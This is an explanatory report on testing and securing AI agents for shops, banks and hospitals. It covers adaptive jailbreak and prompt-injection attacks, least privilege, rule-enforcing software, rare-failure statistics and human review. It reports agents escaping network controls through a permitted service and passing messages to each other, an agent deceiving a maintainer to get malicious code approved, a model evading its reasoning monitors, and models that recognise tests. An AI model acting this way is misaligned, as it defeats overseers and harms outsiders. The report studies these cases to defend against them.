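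A dishonest customer can easily send 100 slightly different complaints, each about a cheap item. The shop should limit how many complaints it accepts from one account, but the customer may also be able to rent the same model and practise in private, where the shop will never see the failed attempts.

### Attackers who adapt

The success rate of a fixed list of attacks is an average over the list, and real attackers don't choose from the list at random. If a developer tries 1,000 attacks and two work, the success rate is 0.2%. An attacker who discovers one of those two will succeed far more often.

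Fixed lists of attacks can also make new models look safer than they are. Gray Swan took its attacks from contests held in early 2026, before Astra's release, so the people who devised them were trying to beat older models. OpenAI says its own older models did worse on a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model into giving forbidden help) partly because the prompts had been written to defeat them. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach both to train its models and to test them, so Astra's 99.79% is partly a score on familiar material. The jailbreak test is better designed, because OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

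*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the difference can be. The researchers tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original developers had reported near-zero attack success rates. These defences are older than Astra, so the experiment is not direct evidence of Astra's weaknesses, but it shows that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks may be very weak evidence of security.

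A more informative test lets the attacker see the agent's response, revise the attack and try again, and reports how the attacker's success rate grows with the number of attempts. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, and counts the model as passing only if it resists every attempt. A hospital could ask a supplier to do the same for prompt injection, using the hospital's own tools and the kinds of document its agent will read, because results from a coding agent may be a poor guide to how well an agent that reads referral letters resists attack.

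### Training agents to respect limits

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident partly by changing how it trains its models. It plans to penalise unauthorised behaviour across more of its reinforcement learning, add examples of the harm that agents can do to outsiders, and set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. These measures address the cause of overstepping and could also help against prompt injection, since an agent that refuses to exceed its authority will refuse no matter who asks it to.

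Written instructions can have some of the same effect. In its office tests, OpenAI gave agents a confirmation policy that set out when to pause for the user's approval. The table shows the share of tasks with an unauthorised or harmful outcome.

| | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any such outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
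| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only a little, but Astra did better overall without the policy than Sol did with it. OpenAI designed these tasks to be confusing, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the rates in ordinary offices should be lower. Even so, an agent that makes an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of confusing cases shouldn't have unrestricted use of a company's bank account.

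These rates should be reported alongside a measure of useful work, because an agent that did nothing would score a perfect 0%. An agent that gives up at the first error message is nearly as useless, and OpenAI regards persistence as crucial for complex tasks. When an agent meets a barrier, it should look for a permitted alternative and, if there is none, report the problem and stop. Developers can test for this by deliberately blocking a task and recording how the agent responds. They should count failed attempts to overstep as well as successful ones. Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, gives similar advice on monitoring in TechTarget's article, because failed attempts show how an agent explores its boundaries.

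However, training can't guarantee consistent behaviour. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton team told US standards officials that an agent can break security rules without any attacker or hidden aim, because it behaves differently from one run to the next. Their example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. Customers would soon learn to resubmit rejected claims, and even if an agent wrongly approved an invalid claim only one time in five, a customer who submitted it five times would have a 67% chance of getting a refund.

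The gains may not last from one model to the next either: problems with scope were one reason OpenAI withheld Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Monitoring can catch some of what training misses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all customer use of Astra with tools. It also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. If this trend continues, reading only the reasoning will become less useful, so monitors should also examine the agent's actions. AISI discovered its incident through unusual network traffic, but the behaviour had been going on for three days by then, which is too long for a bank to wait to discover an unauthorised payment.

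### Least privilege

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives each user or program only the access it needs for its task, and only while it needs it. It works against both routes to unauthorised action because it doesn't depend on why the agent tries something. As Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance puts it in TechTarget, "instruction is not containment". If an agent must not reach a system, the company should block its access rather than rely on telling it to stay out.

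For the kettle refund, the shop could give the agent a temporary key that opens one customer's order, allows a refund of up to £40 to the card that paid for it, and expires after ten minutes. A hidden instruction to send £900 to another card would then fail, even if the model tried to follow it. The agent would also be unable to exceed its limit to help the customer. Hunt recommends giving each agent its own identity, a list of permitted tools, and limits on how much it can spend and how often it can act. He would start with read-only access and gradually add narrow powers.

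The restriction also blocks some legitimate but unusual requests. Some customers will have closed the card they paid with, and the agent can't help them. If 3% of 1,000 weekly requests come from such customers, a clerk has 30 extra cases to handle each week. The shop could extend the key to cover store credit, which would save the clerk some work but give an attacker something else to steal. Each organisation has to weigh the extra work against the possible theft for itself, but it can estimate both.

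Companies tend to go wrong by considering only which tools they have given an agent, and not what those tools can reach. OpenAI's research agents had no direct internet access, but the service they used to install software could reach the internet. Many of the agents also shared one login to that service, which let them leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. In a hospital, an agent with permission to send letters to patients may be able to send them anywhere, and one that can edit its own settings may be able to grant itself more access. Since the incident, OpenAI has been restricting the services that high-risk work can reach and putting two separate layers of network control around that work, so that one faulty control is no longer enough to let an agent out. AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

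### Separating instructions from data

Least privilege can't stop a prompt injection from making an agent misuse its legitimate powers. An email assistant that needs to read and send messages has all the access required to leak a confidential one. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that tackles this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

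CaMeL divides the work between two models and ordinary software. The first model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs, but it can't call any tools. The software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks the information against a policy before each action.

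In a refund system, the shop's trusted request would be to find the order, establish what the customer says is wrong, check the policy and pay the amount on the order to the original card. The customer's message would go only to the second model, which might return "arrived cracked". An instruction hidden in the message couldn't add a payment to the program, because the first model never reads the message. If the program did take an amount from the message, the software would have a record that the figure came from the customer and could reject it under the policy.

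On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email, travel and bank accounts, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The protection therefore prevents the agent from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise do. Many banks would accept that loss. The loss will be greater for work in which the untrusted text determines the steps. "Do what the supplier's email asks" is a reasonable request to a human assistant, but CaMeL's first model would have to read the email to plan the job, which the design doesn't allow.

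The separation also doesn't ensure that the information is true. The second model can still misread a message, or a customer can lie in it. If an attacker persuades the second model to report a scratched kettle as a dangerous electrical fault, the program will use the false report and may pay a claim the shop should have refused.

### Rules that software enforces

CaMeL's policy check is useful on its own. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, and before anything happens, ordinary software compares the proposal with a set of rules. For refunds, the software might allow a payment only if

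- the amount, plus any earlier refunds on the order, is no more than the customer paid;
- the money goes to the card that paid for the order;
- the courier's records show delivery within the last 30 days.

The software never reads the complaint, so an instruction hidden there can't change its decision. It also gives the same answer every time, so a customer gains nothing by asking again. Rules like these would prevent many of the wrong refunds in the Princeton team's airline tests.

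A company can go further and prove that its rules always hold. Automated reasoning uses logic to check every case that a rule covers, whereas testing checks only a sample. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced Greenlight, an automated reasoning service for agents, on 1 December 2026. In an interview reported by Mint, Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president responsible for agents, said that Greenlight would offer "mathematical certainty" and stop rogue and unpredictable behaviour. He also said that many agents get stuck in security reviews because companies can't guarantee that the agents will always obey the rules.

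Sivasubramanian is selling the product, which is still in preview, and he gave no figures for how many violations it prevents or how much legitimate work it blocks. The idea behind it is sound, and Amazon says it has used automated reasoning internally for a decade. But an agent that is certain to obey a set of rules could still do harm.

### The limits of a formal guarantee

A proof shows that every action the software permits satisfies the rule. It excludes harmful actions only if the rule forbids all of them, and the people who write the rule have to establish that separately.

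Software can enforce a rule correctly without achieving the rule's purpose. If a shop sets a limit of £50 per refund, an agent could still pay a customer £1,000 in 20 refunds, and the software would approve each one. The shop could limit the total for each order, but the agent might then issue store credit, which the rule doesn't cover. The network controls in the Hugging Face incident failed similarly. They blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents went through a service that the controls allowed.

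The rule also depends on the software receiving accurate facts. If refunds require a note that the goods arrived damaged, and the agent writes the notes, the agent can satisfy the rule even when the goods were not damaged. The third refund rule above avoids this by using the courier's records. Similarly, a hospital could require software to check a patient's kidney function before an agent renews a prescription. The software should take the result from the laboratory's system, not from the agent's summary. The check can still be wrong if the last blood test was inaccurate or is out of date.

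Software also can't enforce a requirement as vague as prescribing only what suits the patient. A hospital can replace it with narrower rules about doses, allergies and interactions. These will prevent many serious errors, but they will also block some prescriptions for which doctors have good reasons to make an exception. The agent or a person still has to judge anything the rules don't cover.

Requiring human approval doesn't remove the problem, because software can confirm that someone approved an action but not that they understood it. In AISI's incident, the malicious code needed a maintainer's approval, and the agent tried to get it by deception. If the maintainer had believed the people the agent invented, software that enforced the approval requirement perfectly would still have let the code through.

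## Showing that serious failures are rare

Software can enforce written rules, but a hospital or bank must rely on an agent's judgement for everything else, so it first needs evidence that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes. A short test without failures is weak evidence, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of handling 100 cases without a failure.

### How many trials it takes

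Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials that an agent failing at that rate would get through them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The number of trials is therefore about 3/*p*.

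| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Agent-hours, if each trial lasts eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 240,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 24 million |

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

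By the same rule, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. If physicians found nothing wrong in the first 250 renewals of a medicine in Utah, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study in which an OpenAI model never misgraded work in 2,800 runs, which rules out only rates above about 0.11%. Anthropic's review of 141,000 evaluation runs found three cases of models breaking into outside organisations, or about one in 47,000. A test of 3,000 runs would miss a failure that rare 94% of the time.

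Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials if it never fails during the test, and about 4,700 if it fails once. The tester has to count that failure rather than start again. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test, but if the developer can run the test ten times and report the best result, the chance rises to 40%.

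Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent must fail no more than about once in 28,000 trials. A developer who has to show that an agent meets a limit should therefore aim for a much lower failure rate, or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

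### Independent and representative trials

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A tester might reach 3,000 runs by giving an agent 100 tasks 30 times each. If the agent always gets the same result on the same task, those runs count as only 100 trials. That is enough to rule out failure on more than about 3% of tasks. Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency, but showing that failures are rare requires many different tasks.

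The trials must also resemble the work the agent will do. Suppose pregnant patients make up one in 200 renewals and the agent mishandles all of them. A random sample of 3,000 renewals will include about 15 of these cases, which is enough to expose the problem, but trials drawn from a men's clinic won't expose it however many the hospital runs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%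 of them. Testing one answer per request clearly missed most of the requests that could produce a harmful answer from this model. The results are only weak evidence about a hospital's agent, because the models are small and the requests were openly harmful.

### Why testing alone fails for the strictest targets

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers running one copy would wait about ten billion hours, or over a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

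Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to about one in 1,300. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first, and each one that remains takes longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

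Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a clean test. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t* + *t*₀)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an observer needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours already, or to have had strong grounds for trusting the program before testing began. Testing for 1,000 hours adds almost no support to the belief that a program will last a million.

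Agents are cheaper to copy than flight computers, so more of them can be tested at once. A million copies could complete three billion hours in about four months. At £1 an hour, that would cost £3 billion, excluding the cost of checking the results, and the copies would need enough different cases to keep the trials independent. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that receives few inputs and can process them quickly. By their figures, testing would take only about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each input could be tested in a tenth of a second. Testing an agent that reviews a few large loans a day might take nearly as little time if the bank had enough old applications with known correct answers, but few banks have the millions required.

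Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Testing works well for moderate targets, such as one failure in 1,000 refunds.

### What engineers do instead

Aviation certifiers rely largely on how developers build and check their software. The guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote described good practice and the documents a developer must produce. It set no numerical limit on software errors because its writers didn't trust any available method of estimating them. The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,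 the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

Good development practice is limited evidence that a product will be reliable. If all *n* products made with a company's method have met their reliability target, an observer who knew nothing else should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After eight successes in a row, that chance is only 90%. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long clean test helps, but not dramatically. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is therefore unlikely to establish a rate of one failure in a billion by combining several kinds of modest evidence.

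Their other answer is to design the surroundings so that nobody needs near-perfect software. The British nuclear regulator's limit on reliability claims for computer-based safety systems pushes plants towards separate and simpler protection. A later method, described in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, puts this into simple arithmetic. A complex system works alongside a second one so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If either can prevent the accident, then

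probability that both fail ≤ probability that the complex system fails × probability that the simple one has a fault

This works because a faultless system never fails, however difficult the case. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 prescriptions, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that a short dose-checking program has any fault. The risk of a dangerous dose getting through is then at most about one in 100,000. Showing a risk that low by testing the agent alone would take 300,000 failure-free prescriptions. The engineers have to justify their 1% estimate, which must include the chance that the dose limits are wrong. They may also be overconfident about the agent and the program for the same reasons. Even so, this is a far more practical way to support a strong claim than more testing.

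### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether an agent passed or failed each request misses differences in how likely it was to fail. An agent may refuse two dangerous requests even if it would refuse one every time and the other only 99 times in 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this difference to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

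They first estimate each request's elicitation probability, *P*, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a single attempt. They convert it to a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *P*)

and rank the requests. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and storms, the highest scores often follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

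For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the worst request in 10,000 would have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could predict this danger before any test had produced a dangerous answer.

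To check the method, the team generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

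Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate, but a smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave good forecasts. The team never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They assumed that requests in deployment would be the same kind as those in the test, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens when that assumption fails. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in use will include about 100. Results on ordinary prompts don't help predict the dangerous ones, so extrapolating from them gives the wrong failure rate. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts for all 11 models tested underestimated the probability that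 a response would begin with an offensive word.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its behaviour on common inputs is a better guide to its behaviour on rare ones, instead of changing the forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple maze with rare traps. The training also lowered the worst-case risk. These are toy problems, but the idea deserves more attention because a hospital could plan around an agent whose rare failures were predictable.

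### Making failures more common on purpose

Another way to measure a rare failure is to study a version of the model that fails more often. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample its answers, and correct for the alteration. With *q* as the probability of an answer *x* from the unsafe version, *p* as its probability from the original, and *h* as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

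estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

If 200 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that version was 2,000 times more likely than the original to give each harmful answer, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The researchers matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

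Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rate of rare failures by taking the difference between a model before and after safety training and reversing it until failures are common. In their main example, a model writes code that compares two secret tokens, and fails if the comparison's running time could leak information about the secret. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. They estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

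*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, the lowest so far. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and many of the events were as simple as a particular token appearing. For events rarer than one in ten million, the smaller model's estimates had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That would be accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that an agent just meets a limit on its failure rate.

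These methods can underestimate the rate of failure if they amplify the wrong kind. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a model that sometimes calls its user a buffoon. If testers mix in a less safe model that tends to say "numbskull" instead, "numbskull" becomes more common but "buffoon" doesn't. The testers then extrapolate from the wrong insult and underestimate the total. A hospital would have the same problem if an altered agent prescribed the wrong drug more often but missed kidney disease no more often than before.

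None of these methods is yet a test for agents in sensitive uses. Yang and colleagues warn that the correction *p*/*q* can become very unstable over a long output because it multiplies over every token. Most of the experiments involved short answers, while an agent's eight-hour job includes many decisions and responses from outside software. The tester also needs access to the model's internal workings or its exact word probabilities, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Developers have this access, so regulators could reasonably ask them to try these methods first.

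### Searching and simulation

Testers can also search directly for inputs that make an agent fail. This is the best way to find faults to fix, but Yang and colleagues point out that finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens. An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence of safety. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs for a search to give confidence that a system will never behave catastrophically.

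Simulation lets testers control how often difficult cases occur. Suppose one laboratory result in 1,000 arrives in the wrong units. A simulator can put this error in every case. If the agent handles 3,000 different such cases without a failure, its failure rate when the units are wrong is probably below one in 1,000. Wrong units should then cause fewer than one failure per million cases overall. Showing this by testing ordinary cases would take three million of them.

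The hospital would have to repeat this for every rare condition that matters, and know how often each occurs. The simulator can't include a condition that nobody thought of, and simulated patients may be simpler than real ones.

A related method, subset simulation, estimates the chance of a rare failure in stages. Testers can split a one-in-a-million failure into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage is reached, and measure each stage with far fewer runs than the whole failure would need. They need a score for how close a run has come to failure, and designing one normally takes expert knowledge. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to avoid that by using a safety model's internal representations. Such a score is harder to define for a loan decision than for a pressure tank, because an agent may go from a sound judgement to an illegal one in a single step.

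### The joint testing exercise

Every calculation so far assumes that the tester recognises a failure. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* illustrates how hard that is. It was the third exercise by an international network of government bodies, after two in November 2024 and February 2025, and its main purpose was to improve methods of testing agents. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

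Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 tools, in nine languages including English, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked those judgments.

The judges disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages they were too lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. With that much disagreement, an AI judge alone can't show that failures are rare. In 3,000 runs, a 23% disagreement rate would mean about 690 disputed verdicts, while an agent at a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs would fail about three times. Disagreement might be lower on routine work than on these tasks, but it would have to be far lower for an AI judge to be enough.

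If a judge catches a share *s* of failures at random, the number of clean runs needed rises from 3/*p* to 3/(*ps*). A judge that catches three-quarters of them would require 4,000 clean runs instead of 3,000, which is a manageable increase. A judge that never recognises one type of failure is a greater danger, because no number of runs will reveal that type. People should therefore read some of the runs that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged.

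Agents were slightly safer in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but this varied by model and type of task, and English was sometimes worse. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. In the network's earlier exercise with conversational tasks, the pass rate had reached about 99%. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. The network kept the models anonymous, and readers should not take the rates to describe current models. A hospital that serves patients in several languages should still test each language, using human judges who speak it.

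The other part of the exercise, led by AISI, gave two models hacking tasks. On 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the models had run into bugs in the test's virtual machines. The tasks were still solvable, but the results may understate what the agents could do. The same kind of bug that makes an office agent look worse than it is makes a model look safer in a test of dangerous skills.

### Updates

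A record of running without failures applies only to the version of the program that was run. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that the possible loss of reliability has no upper limit. The only direct way to become confident in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

An agent's test results can go out of date quickly, because developers replace models every few months and can change an agent's instructions or tools in an afternoon. A bank that spends ten weeks on 3,000 trials may have to start again when its supplier retires the model. The old results still show which cases were difficult, but they can't show that the new model handles those cases as well as the old one did.

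A bank can reduce the work of retesting by staying on one version of the model, requiring notice of changes, and automating its trials so they can be rerun overnight. It can also enforce its most important limits in separate software that doesn't change with the model. The evidence that this software works remains valid after an update as long as the new agent's proposals go through the same check.

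### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and passes all of those, but otherwise fails once in 500 cases. Only 600 of 3,000 trials would show its normal behaviour. It would have a 30% chance of passing all 3,000, even though its failure rate in use is twice the limit of one in 1,000. Without evaluation awareness, its chance would be about 0.2%. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would show how it behaves in use.

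*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project by LASR Labs and AISI, reports that current models often recognise tests. The benchmark measures how well a model can tell transcripts of real use from transcripts of the kinds of evaluation that developers report in system cards. It also measures how easily models can recognise each evaluation, which helps developers find the tests that most need replacing.

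Measurements of whether models can tell tests from real use can change with the method used. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in results came from which model had produced the transcripts of real use, and that changing that model could alter the ranking of the models being tested. A tested model may only be noticing that the two sets of transcripts differ in writing style. Wording also matters, because a prompt that reveals high awareness in one model can make another appear to be guessing. A low score may therefore mean only that the question was poorly worded for that model.

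An agent that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better because of it. It could know that a refund request is artificial and still process it as it would a real one, or behave worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt in a simulation. Testers therefore need to measure the change in behaviour as well as the recognition. One way is to run matched cases, some obviously artificial and some copied closely from real records, and compare the failure rates. Realistic tools also help, which is partly why the joint exercise recommended them. The most convincing comparison is with the agent's behaviour in actual use.

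### Evidence from use

In a staged release, a company gives an agent a small share of the work, monitors it, and increases the share if the results are good. Because the agent is doing real work, the cases are representative, at least of the customers in the first stage, and the agent has less reason to think it is being tested.

A shop with 1,000 refund requests a week might start by giving an agent 100 of them each week. The agent would take 30 weeks to handle 3,000 requests. Giving it every request would cut that to three weeks, but a fault would affect ten times as many customers before anyone noticed. A model's developer, with millions of uses a day, can collect evidence far faster than any one customer. But its customers have built different systems around the model, so the failure rate could be low overall and still be high at one hospital.

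Monitoring counts only the failures that someone detects. Customers will probably complain if they receive too little, but may not if they receive too much. A wrong prescription may take weeks to cause symptoms, so a first week without reported failures is weak evidence that an agent is prescribing correctly.

Companies can learn faster by counting near misses. If separate software stops 99 dangerous actions for every one that gets through, a company will see from the blocked attempts that an agent is getting worse long before it would from injuries. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest extending their forecasts by having a developer keep measuring the riskiest requests in live use and estimate how much longer the system could run at low risk. This would make their method less dependent on a test set that may not match real requests.

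Staged release limits the number of deaths at each stage by starting with fewer patients, but a hospital must still expose many people to the risk to get the evidence. To establish through use that an agent kills fewer than one patient in 10,000, the hospital would need to treat about 30,000 patients without a death from the agent's errors. If the agent's true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the agent would be expected to kill three patients in a group that size.

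The hospital can gather some of the evidence safely by letting the agent process real cases while doctors make all the decisions. This doesn't test how the agent handles the consequences of its own actions, such as a patient reacting badly to a drug it chose. The hospital also can't have a record of safe use before the first use, so if a harm must not happen even once, it needs a safeguard that it can test without patients. Otherwise, it has to withhold the power to cause that harm from the agent.

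## Human review and the gradual extension of autonomy

An agent that isn't reliable enough to work alone may still be useful if people check some of its work. An oversight policy specifies which of the agent's actions or results a person must review. A good policy selects those most likely to be wrong, but it helps only if reviewers notice the mistakes.

### What review can add

Suppose an agent audits 1,000 patient records for a hospital and gets 200 of them wrong. Clinicians check the 300 results in which the agent is least confident, and the hospital accepts the other 700 unchecked. If the 300 contain 150 of the errors and the clinicians correct them all, 50 errors remain and accuracy rises from 80% to 95%.

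Clinicians who catch only 70% of the errors in front of them correct 105, which leaves 95 errors and an accuracy of 90.5%. If the agent's confidence is uninformative, the 300 results contain only about 60 errors, and even perfect clinicians raise accuracy to just 86%. In general,

accuracy after review = 1 − *e* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

where *e* is the agent's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that reach a reviewer, and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer corrects. With *s* at 75% and *c* at 70%, review removes only about half of the errors (0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5%). The policy therefore depends on the agent's discrimination, that is, on whether its confidence drops when it is wrong.

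Each additional check tends to achieve less than the one before. Half of the first 300 results were wrong, so a perfect clinician corrects one error for every two results she checks. Among the other 700, she would correct one for every 14. Clinicians can also introduce mistakes. If they wrongly change 10% of the 150 correct results they see, they add 15 errors, and accuracy falls from 90.5% to 89%.

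### Scale AI's READY method

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step procedure for choosing how much review an agent needs. Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services for AI, published the paper in September 2026.

1. The organisation defines what counts as a successful result, sets a reliability target, and states what it assumes about its reviewers and costs.
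2. The agent works through a set of representative cases. The testers record whether each result was right and how confident the agent was.
3. On one part of the cases, the testers look for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target. In the simplest version, the policy is a confidence threshold, and a person reviews everything below it. The agent has already finished its work, so they can try every threshold on the saved results.
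4. The testers freeze the policy and apply it to cases they did not use to choose it. The system qualifies only if the lower limit of a 95% confidence estimate reaches the target.

The method's measure of reliability covers the agent and its reviewers together:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted results + share reviewed × accuracy after review

For the hospital with fallible clinicians, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 92.9% + 0.3 × 85%, or 90.5%. The 85% overstates how well the clinicians caught errors, because half of the results they reviewed were already right. They missed three in ten of the errors they saw.

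The last step matters because a threshold may look best on one set of cases partly by luck. In their clinical study, Chatrath and colleagues allowed for this by choosing thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points. With that margin, 95% of policies across a range of targets passed the final test, compared with 46% without it.

### The clinical-audit study

The researchers tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about past patient care, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the patient's record, applied the relevant clinical standard and gave one of four verdicts: yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous. The researchers chose policies using 375 of the questions and tested them on the other 375.

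Two systems were almost equally accurate when they worked alone on the first half, but they needed very different amounts of review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy working alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases reviewed to qualify at 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| The same, if reviewers are right 80% of the time instead of 90% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
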